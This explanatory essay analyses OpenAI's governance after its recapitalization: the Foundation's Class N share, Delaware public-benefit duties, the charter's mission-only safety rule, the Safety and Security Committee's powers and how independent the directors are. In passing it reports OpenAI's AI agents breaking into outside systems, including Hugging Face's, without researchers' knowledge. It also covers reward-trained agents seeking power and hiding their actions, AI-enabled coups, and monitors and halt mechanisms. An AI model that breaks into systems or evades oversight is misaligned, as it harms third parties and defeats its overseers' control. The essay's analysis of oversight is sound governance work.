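The Class N share is unusually strong compared with ordinary shareholder control, because even the majority owner of a normal company can lose control by selling shares. Fried and Reiter give the example of the Hershey Trust, a charitable trust that can choose every director of the Hershey chocolate company because it has roughly 80% of the votes. The trust would lose that power if it sold enough of its stock.

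At OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a mission-focused body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust also appoints directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders control the shareholder vote that chooses the other three. Fried and Reiter write that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can dismiss the trustees. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power over the Foundation.

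The Foundation's control compares less well with what the nonprofit had before the recapitalization, when its directors managed the business themselves and did not need a special share or a list of vetoes. Fried and Reiter find the new structure "very similar" to the one OpenAI set up in 2019, except that the profit cap is gone. Not For Private Gain calls the new structure a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control.

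Fried and Reiter mainly ask whether investors can restrain the people responsible for the mission, and investors mostly can't under either structure. Not For Private Gain instead examines how much control the nonprofit has over the business, and that control does seem to have weakened. In November 2023, four members of a six-person board dismissed Altman in a single decision. The Foundation's directors would now have to act through a second board, and apparently get the support of two-thirds of its non-employee members.

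The strongest argument for the Class N share is that OpenAI had planned to leave the nonprofit without control. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals would have. She also worried about the directors who sit on both boards, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

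If those directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N share could protect Altman. Not For Private Gain points out that the share would then mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft, who at most companies could help replace the board. Assuming the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, Altman can survive any attempt to remove him if five of the other ten directors support him.

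## What must directors put first when safety is at stake?

Directors chosen by the Foundation can't simply do what it wants, because a company's directors owe duties to the company. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned in May 2025 that replacing directors who put profit first might not help, since the new ones would owe the same duties and might have to make the same decisions. The company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) now changes those duties, but only for safety and security.

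### The ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board would probably comply whether it gave up a large profit for a modest public benefit or a large public benefit for a modest profit.

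Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts did not rule on these duties until July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that was running short of cash. A committee of its directors accepted financing that would let two existing investors raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would conflict with the balance that section 365 requires.

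The ruling applies beyond sales of control. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, read it as confirming that PBC directors never have a singular duty to maximize stockholder value. So even without a special rule, OpenAI's directors could lawfully delay a model for safety, or consider shareholders' financial interests as a reason to release it.

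### The exception in OpenAI's charter

The mission-only rule removes that second option. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's board must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". That last phrase also excludes the interests of employees, customers and business partners, except where they bear on the mission. The same standard applies to decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

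The memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. This section puts a corporation's board in charge of its business "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation law or the charter. A charter can therefore limit the board's exercise of its powers and duties, or give some of them to other people. OpenAI needed both options because its charter restricts what the company's directors may consider and recognizes decisions by a Foundation committee.

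The charter's safety rule would probably survive a legal challenge, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. An investor might argue that section 365 says directors "shall" balance three interests, so a charter can't tell them to ignore one. But Delaware courts give companies wide freedom to write their own charters, and section 365 itself lets a board give the public benefit a great deal of weight.

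### What the new rule kept and what it narrowed

Before the recapitalization, the mission came first on every subject, including prices, partnerships and lobbying as well as the release of a dangerous model. Under the for-profit company's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, the duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

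On safety and security, the new mission-only rule is stricter than the old one. The operating agreement ranked profit below the mission but did not forbid directors to consider it, whereas the new rule bars them from considering shareholders' profit at all. On other matters, the mission no longer takes priority over profit, and the ordinary balance applies. Not For Private Gain welcomed what remained of the mission's priority but regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions in which money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

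The Foundation's directors still have to act for the mission on every subject. Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether to lobby against a state AI safety law that would cost it money. The nine people who sit on both boards may consider the savings for shareholders when they act as company directors, but as Foundation directors they have to ask whether the lobbying serves humanity. If they concluded that it didn't, the Foundation couldn't veto it, because lobbying isn't one of the six actions that need its approval. The Foundation would have to work through the company's board.

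### Did OpenAI drop "safely" from its mission?

Directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, so its wording matters more than it would at another PBC. In February 2026, a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI had weakened that wording.

The evidence came from the mission statements in the nonprofit's tax returns, which Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026) collects for 2016 to 2024. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, compared the recent ones in an article that The Week published as *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). In the returns for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without being constrained by a need for financial return. In the 2024 return, it was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim wrote in Fortune that the changes signaled a higher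 priority for profits than for safety. The Claims Journal version (2026) also mentions the mission-only rule, which is evidence against that conclusion.

A charity's legal mission is set in its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return. The return asks for a brief description of the organization's "mission or most significant activities". As Willison notes, the answer has some legal weight, because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its exemption. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the OpenAI nonprofit's certificate in its open letter of April 2025, ten months before the dispute. The purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", already without the word "safely".

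In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public changes to the mission since the restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card* is therefore wrong to say that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission, if "mission" means the legal mission rather than the description on a tax form.

The critics have a better example in the company's old operating agreement, which described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The company replaced that agreement with a charter that uses the nonprofit's mission statement, which doesn't include the word "safe". The change may not matter much in practice, because an AI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Still, an explicit safety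 requirement would have made it harder to argue that a risky release served the mission because its benefits were large.

### A delay that costs a billion dollars

Imagine that OpenAI is about to release a model and its testers ask for three more months. The figures here are invented, and real directors would have much vaguer ones:

- The delay would cost the shareholders $1 billion in profit.
- There is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would let criminals do $10 billion of damage to other people. The extra testing would find and fix it.
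- The public would lose $200 million of benefits, beyond what users pay, by waiting for the model.

The delay avoids expected damage of 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million. If the directors may count the shareholders' $1 billion loss, the delay costs $1.2 billion in total, and they could reasonably release the model now. They could also reasonably delay it, since the law doesn't make them give every dollar equal weight. If they may consider only the mission, they compare $500 million of avoided harm with $200 million of lost benefits, which favors the delay.

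| What a director might consider | If it is a safety question | If it is a commercial question |
|---|---|---|
| The shareholders' lost profit | Must ignore it | Must weigh it |
| The risk of harm to the public | Must weigh it, as part of the mission | Must weigh it |
| Benefits the public would have to wait for | May weigh them, as part of the mission | May weigh them |
| Employees' shares losing value | Must ignore it | May weigh it |
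| Less money for OpenAI's safety research | Probably may weigh it, if it affects the mission | May weigh it |

The rule doesn't always favor caution. The mission is to benefit humanity, and delaying a release can deprive people of medical advances as well as protect them from accidents. If the public would lose $700 million in benefits by waiting, a director who considered only the mission could vote for immediate release.

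Directors can also consider money as a means to the mission. In an ordinary corporation, according to a court ruling that Greco and Guarnera quote, directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally", to increase long-term value for stockholders. The mission-only rule roughly reverses this. A director can't argue that shareholders would lose $1 billion, but could argue that OpenAI needs the $1 billion to do safety research or to stay ahead of a less careful competitor. Such arguments are hard to exclude because they are sometimes correct. This is probably the rule's biggest weakness, since almost any commercial gain can be described as money for the mission.

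### Who decides what counts as safety?

The example depends on the directors treating the delay as a safety issue. If management presented it to them as a choice of launch date, they might apply the ordinary balance without noticing that a stricter rule was available.

Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy report that the company's charter leaves "safety and security decisions" undefined. The California Attorney General's memorandum partly clarifies the term by stating that the mission-only rule covers every decision committee members make in that role. The rule should therefore apply if the committee reviews the three-month delay. But the passage the memorandum quotes about the committee's authority concerns safety practices in "model development and deployment", and many other decisions could also affect safety, such as how much computing power safety researchers get, whether to sell models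 to the military, and how many people to assign to monitoring.

A broad definition has good support. The rule covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which is wider than the release of models, and the Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings wanted to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. But the broadest reading would cover almost everything an AI company does, including raising money to train its next model. Directors would then have almost no decisions left to make under the ordinary balance, which the attorneys general presumably didn't intend when they limited the rule to safety and security.

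In practice, the managers who prepare the board's papers probably decide first how to classify a question. This gives Altman some influence over which standard the directors apply to his proposals. The company's directors can disagree with him, and the committee can settle the matter by taking up the question itself, if it knows about it. An attorney general could later argue in court that the classification was wrong.

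OpenAI could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing its interpretation. In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain said OpenAI had not done so, and asked it to disclose the contract language that gives the committee its approval right. The coalition also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company's systems that July. The break-in is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what the directors considered. They could have thought only about the mission and still supervised the company badly, or they might not have known about the problem.

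### How far would a court enforce the rule?

Delaware's courts are reluctant to second-guess directors. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the business judgment rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Under this rule, judges mostly examine how directors reached a decision, so it can turn out very badly without being a breach of duty.

PBC directors have similar protection by statute. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties when they balance the required interests in an informed and disinterested way, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of the result. The court dismissed the claims against the directors in the MPower case on this basis. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and they challenged only its search for other financing, not how it had balanced all three interests.

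Section 365(b) covers decisions that involve balancing, so it may not protect a decision under OpenAI's mission-only rule, which forbids balancing. The general business judgment rule would probably apply instead. Either way, a director who honestly thought a release served humanity would be fairly safe from liability, even if most experts disagreed.

Directors who break the rule may also owe no damages. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Simmerman and colleagues call such clauses "customary" and report that the court thought MPower's would have protected its directors. If OpenAI's charter has the usual clause, a director who carelessly treated a safety issue as a commercial one would probably owe nothing. A court could still order the company to change course, since these clauses cover only damages.

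Knowingly breaking the charter is more serious, because courts generally treat it as bad faith. If an email showed that a director had recognized a safety issue but voted for release to protect the share price, the usual clause wouldn't protect that director. But such evidence would be rare. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the interests they must balance. A well-advised OpenAI board would presumably record only reasons based on the mission, whatever its members privately thought. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to require that the committee's major safety decisions be recorded as they are made. These records would be harder to revise later, though they wouldn't show a motive that nobody wrote down.

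The rule may still influence the board's decisions before anyone goes to court. A director of an ordinary PBC who voted to release a risky model could say that shareholders stood to lose $1 billion and that the law required the board to weigh their loss. An OpenAI director who offered that defense would be admitting a breach of the charter. The rule also protects directors who vote for a delay, because shareholders would struggle to sue them for ignoring a loss that the charter required them to ignore. The law therefore supports a director who resists Altman on safety when he argues from revenue. He can still argue that a delay would harm the mission, and directors who trust his judgment may agree.

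## What can the Safety and Security Committee stop?

The Foundation exercises most of its powers over the company through the company's board. The Safety and Security Committee is an exception, because it can require the company to make a model safer, or halt the model's release, without anyone replacing a director. What else it can stop depends partly on two documents that OpenAI hasn't published.

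### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI announced the committee on May 28, 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Counting Altman, the chief executive, six of the nine members worked for the business they were reviewing. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

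The membership changed almost completely that September. On September 15 the nonprofit's directors signed the document that defines the committee's authority, a unanimous written consent, which lets a board pass a resolution without meeting. The next day OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter would chair an independent committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency. Altman and the other employees were no longer on it.

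Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, according to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. If nobody has left since 2024, the committee now has five members. Kolter and Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are also directors of the company. Assuming the committee decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least one company director to stop anything.

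The public documents don't bar company insiders from the Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's memorandum reserves three of the company's committees for independent directors, but on the Safety and Security Committee only the chair is barred from the company's board. Altman could therefore rejoin as an ordinary member, unless the unpublished consent forbids it.

### Oversight, approval and the power to halt

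The committee's broadest power is to oversee and review OpenAI's safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". This lets members ask questions and criticize the answers, but oversight alone wouldn't let them forbid anything.

They can also require "mitigation measures", such as extra testing or stronger filters against questions about weapons. These measures can include halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power is valuable because the thresholds only cover dangers that OpenAI has thought of and knows how to measure. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the same power and calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety.

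Finally, the memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. On its face this is stronger than a power to halt, which would let a release go ahead if the members were busy or hadn't heard about the model. An approval right would make the company wait for them.

However, the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and it isn't clear what that practice was. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing the most severe risks, described the process in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". That sounds more like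 reviewing decisions than approving them. But Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Not For Private Gain quotes, mentions requests for more data "prior to final review". If he meant the committee's own review, OpenAI was already waiting for the committee's decision before releasing models.

The contract would probably settle the question. OpenAI has to send it, and any material amendments, promptly to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. But Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in place. The coalition had also been asking for the 2024 consent since its November 2025 statement. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't currently verify the terms of the approval right, so they have little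 reason to assume it is strong.

### Could the full board overrule the committee?

If the committee halted a release and the Foundation's other directors disagreed, they might claim a right to overrule it. Under Delaware law, a board can usually dissolve a committee it created or change its powers, and the memorandum allows for a "successor committee". When OpenAI reorganized the committee in 2024, it also said the committee would oversee model launches along with the full board.

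If the committee has the five members listed above, the other six of the Foundation's eleven directors are Altman, Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. They have a bare majority, so they could outvote a united committee only if all six agreed, including Altman, who would be voting on his own proposal. If he didn't vote, they could at most tie 5–5, which would normally leave the committee's decision in place.

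There is also a good argument that the board can't overrule the committee at all. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and that authority would mean little if the board could reverse every halt.

A board that wanted a different decision could replace the committee's members instead. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement protects members from removal, and both name Kolter only as the initial chair. New members would have the same authority as the old ones, so the change probably wouldn't require notice to California.

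The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives Bonta no veto. It also sets no minimum notice period, since the 21-day rule doesn't cover changes to the committee, so a day's warning might be enough. Bonta could still go to court and argue that removing the committee's power to halt releases breaks the promise that the committee will keep it.

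### How does the committee find out about a problem?

Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive the information the company regularly gives its directors, plus anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. (The memorandum guarantees this only to the chair, not to Christiano.) The company's directors therefore can't properly discuss a dangerous model without Kolter knowing about it. But if managers don't tell the board about a problem, they don't have to tell him either.

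The public texts don't require managers to alert the committee between meetings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how it complies with AI safety laws, describes a plan for responding to safety incidents. Under that plan, OpenAI judges how severe an incident is and notifies "appropriate internal teams". The framework mentions the committee only once, as a body that will receive material updates to the framework "for oversight". OpenAI may have stricter internal rules that it hasn't published.

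Part-time directors also need help to understand what they are told. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The committee's budget isn't public. When asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer was fair for a question about research, but it is a worrying description of a charity that is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

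The memorandum allows the use of researchers borrowed from the company. They would be reviewing the work of colleagues and managers they might soon return to, and some would hesitate to antagonize them.

Outside evaluators could be more independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organization GovAI, proposes giving them access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate problems. According to GovAI, the chief executives of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments. If the evaluators at OpenAI could report directly to the committee, its members could rely less on management.

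### Does the committee's authority reach internal use?

AI companies use new models themselves before releasing them, which can be dangerous even if no customer ever uses the models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

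Some researchers worry as much about the people using the models. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use AI internally to speed up its research and gain enormous power without the public noticing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined how a few people might seize power outright. Doing this today requires the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The Forethought researchers argue that advanced AI could replace those people, especially if a handful of leaders have exclusive access to the best models or the models are loyal to one person.

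The memorandum's wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could prevent this kind of use at OpenAI. Oversight of "model development and deployment" can easily be read to cover internal use, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the heading "Internal deployment" for use by employees. But the committee's most explicit power is "halting the release" of a model, and a model that stays inside the company hasn't been released.

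A lawyer for the company could argue that the phrase "up to and including halting the release" limits the committee's power, so that it can delay a launch but can't tell employees to stop using a model. The broader reading seems better to the extent that restricting access to a dangerous model is an ordinary mitigation measure. It would also be odd to let the committee oversee a model's development but make it wait for a launch before it could act. And the approval right covers the company's "actions" on safety, which include much more than releases. Still, the public text doesn't expressly say that the committee can stop a training run or take a model away from employees.

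OpenAI's policies are clearer about the risks of unreleased models. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. But these policies mostly tell management what to do, without giving the committee a right to insist on it.

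California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some outside legal pressure. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

OpenAI's framework under SB 53 covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That wording mainly addresses a model evading human control, not an executive giving it a harmful order. Not For Private Gain notes that the *Preparedness Framework* applies more fully to internal use, but only a breach of the weaker SB 53 framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's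 size. The law also gives the committee no additional powers.

### The review steps of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described new safeguards for three stages in a model's life. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarizes them:

| Stage | Who can use the model, and where | Main safeguards |
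|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated computing environments without live internet access during training | Monitors track all activity by the most capable models; if one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work |
| Staff use | Employees, with access to the internet and company systems | OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
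| Release | Outside users | OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines alerts from staff use; outside parties test the most capable models |

The most important step in internal use is the move from research to staff use, because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's own systems. Reviewing the model at this point is better than waiting until release. OpenAI also says it monitors all internal uses that involve tools, such as running code.

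It is unclear how much of this involves the committee. EconoTimes mentions the Safety Advisory Group, which handles disagreements about whether to disclose an incident publicly, but not the committee. Its omission from a news summary doesn't prove that it has no role, and the committee may well review the final step, since the memorandum expressly covers releases. It is much less certain that the committee must approve a model before employees get it. If its approval isn't required, managers could decide by themselves that a model was ready for internal use, which is the hardest use for outsiders to see.

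OpenAI also has a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. Whoever can give that instruction has a lot of practical power, but no public document gives the committee that authority. Kolter would presumably have to ask the company's staff to halt a job.

### If Altman wants to release a model over the committee's objection

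The committee's legal power to halt a release is clearest when the Safety Advisory Group is satisfied and Altman wants to launch, but the committee votes for another month of testing.

If Altman released the model anyway, the company would probably break its contract with the Foundation, which could ask a court to intervene. The decision to sue might belong to the Foundation's full board, most of whose members are also company directors. A court could order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the order would come too late if OpenAI had already published the model's weights, the numbers that let other people run their own copies.

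Some evidence suggests the committee can prevail without going to court. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Its requests for more information had delayed other models. This is encouraging, but Not For Private Gain points out that the details aren't public. A short delay that managers half expected is a much easier test than blocking a model that a competitor is about to match.

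Altman could also argue that he isn't releasing the model if he offers it to twenty corporate customers as a trial, or to a government agency for use on its own systems. The committee could reply that these are deployments, and the contract may say so. If it doesn't, the trial could end before the dispute is settled.

### If he orders employees to use an unreleased model

Suppose Altman asks a small team to use an unreleased model to find weaknesses in a competitor's computer systems. This is plainly a safety and security issue, and breaking into the systems would be a crime. On the broader reading of the memorandum, the committee could forbid the work or take the model away from the team.

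The committee would find it harder to intervene if he used the model to plan how to defeat an AI bill or keep his job, because managers could describe this as ordinary office work. The committee would have to argue that using powerful AI to concentrate power is itself a safety issue. The OpenAI Charter supports that argument, because it commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the Charter probably isn't binding on the company. And if the committee treated every executive's use of AI for lobbying as a safety matter, it would soon be supervising most of the business.

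Who would benefit also matters. If Altman used the model for himself at the company's expense, he would breach his duty of loyalty to the company, and its directors would have their own reasons to object. But they might welcome his using it to make the company more powerful, and on commercial questions they can lawfully consider the shareholders' gain. The committee would then be the main obstacle, and it might have to persuade the directors that the question wasn't commercial.

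The November review steps don't seem designed for this problem. They test whether a model behaves as intended, and a model that followed Altman's instructions might pass easily. Monitors might flag what he asked it to do, but the people who received the alert would usually work for him.

The committee could prepare for such a case by requiring OpenAI to log how executives use unreleased models and to send serious alerts straight to Kolter. Stix and colleagues recommend written policies on who may use internal systems and for what purposes, which would give the people reading the logs a standard to apply. There is no public sign that the committee has required anything like this, though it might not announce such a requirement.

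### If he doesn't tell the committee that a model exists

The committee can't halt a model it doesn't know about. A right to approve models before they are used would help a little, because using one without approval could be a breach even if the members had never heard of it. But someone would have to discover the breach before anyone could act on it.

A new frontier model would be hard to hide, because training one takes a great deal of computing power and many people, and members of the Safety Advisory Group would presumably hear about it. Hiding a modified version of an existing model would be easier. A few engineers might retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or to favor one person's instructions, while the committee believed it had already reviewed that model.

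Employees might report a secret model. SB 53 protects those who work on safety risks if they disclose a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any the report accuses. If a report reached the company's board, Kolter would be entitled to see it. But an employee who knew about the model might not work on safety, might not recognize the danger, or might be one of the engineers who agreed to build it.

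The committee doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. The Foundation could use its right to the company's research and technical help to request a list of every model OpenAI has trained, including modified versions. It could then have independent experts compare the list with records of computing use, though they might miss a small retraining job. Altman could resist the request, but then the committee would at least know it had something to investigate.

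## How independent are the directors from the chief executive?

If Altman defied the committee, the dispute would probably reach the Foundation's full board, which chooses the company's directors. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of that board's eleven members are also directors of the company, which matches OpenAI's announcements.

The table is accurate only if nobody has joined or left since October. Its last column is based on a list that Not For Private Gain (2026) published shortly before Christiano's appointment.

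| Foundation director | Joined | Role on the company's board | Commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Chair since October 2025 | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | 2015; returned March 2024 | Director since October 2025 | Chief executive; invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Director since October 2025 | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer |
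| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Director since October 2025 | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Director since October 2025 | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director since October 2025 | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Observer without a vote | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi, infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Director since October 2025 | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
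| David Vélez | July 2026 | Director since July 2026 | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Director since July 2026 | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Observer without a vote | Joined after the list |

### Most of them arrived after Altman's return

D'Angelo and Altman are the only current directors who were on the board when it briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes D'Angelo as the only one, overlooking Altman. The other nine directors joined during or after Altman's reinstatement. Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025).

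Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, according to NTD. Simo later left the board for a senior executive job under Altman. Six of today's eleven directors, a majority, have joined since Altman's return. The Foundation's directors choose new directors, so Altman could vote on all six.

The six were not necessarily his nominees, since he had one vote each time and there is no public record of who proposed them. But a chief executive has an advantage if he helps choose the people who can replace him. Companies often limit this advantage by leaving nominations to independent directors. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to have an independent nominating committee, but it requires nothing similar at the Foundation, even though the Foundation's board appoints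 the company's directors.

### The appointments of 2026

Vélez founded Nubank in 2013 and built it into a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer, before moving to BNY. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said their experience would be invaluable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock-market debut in 2027.

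The Foundation put both bankers on its own board and the company's. In July, it could have met the states' condition about a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board by keeping either banker off the company's board.

Christiano joined on September 9 for very different reasons. In his statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while warning that these were subjective estimates. He worried mainly that AI may soon automate AI research, which could make progress too fast to manage. He also worried that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

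He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk", and that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices. He listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps a developer can take on its own. No other director has publicly stated a view so likely to conflict with a chief executive's plans.

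Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the conflict of interest in his government role, but it means the center loses the help of one of its experts on that work.

### Why did it take more than ten months?

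The states gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Early in September 2026, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI still didn't have one. Christiano was appointed seven weeks before the deadline (six, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*). The report card says the timing looks "less like proactive governance" and more like public relations during an uproar over safety. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) also notes that the appointment came amid renewed scrutiny of OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge.

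OpenAI had to appoint or reassign someone by late October anyway, so the timing is weak evidence of its motives. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have found a safety expert with a less alarming forecast. But because of the delay, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the Foundation had only one director, Kolter, who didn't also govern the company.

Kolter and Christiano clearly meet the Delaware Department of Justice's version of the condition, which requires two Foundation-only directors in total. It is less clear whether Christiano meets the California Attorney General's version, which requires one "current" Foundation director besides the chair.

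Christiano counts as a "current" director if the word refers to the time of the deadline, but not if it refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the memorandum. In the latter case, one of the longer-serving directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's own description supports this reading, since it says a second Foundation director will "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board.

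The stricter reading fits the wording better, but the looser one will probably prevail. Even the critics behind the report card accept that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. An outsider may also be more independent than a colleague who has just left the company's board. Under the stricter reading, though, the Foundation would now have three directors who are not on the company's board and only eight who are.

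### Six votes out of eleven

If every Foundation director votes and a simple majority decides, the board needs six votes to act. To reach six without Altman, Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation-only directors, need four of the other eight directors, all of whom also govern the company. If a third Foundation-only director held one of those eight seats, the three would need votes from three of the remaining seven.

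If Altman left the room because the decision concerned him, ten directors would remain, and a majority would still be six. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the directors present can decide once more than half the board is there, so in theory four directors could decide a matter at a meeting of six. The memorandum sets no attendance or voting rule of its own. But if the chief executive's job were at stake, nearly every director would presumably attend.

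The commercial ties in the table make an independent majority harder to form. Not For Private Gain lists none for Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone or Kolter. If Christiano has none either, that makes five directors, one short of a majority. Even if all five agreed, they would still need the vote of Altman or a director whose business buys from OpenAI, builds on its models or invests in the same market.

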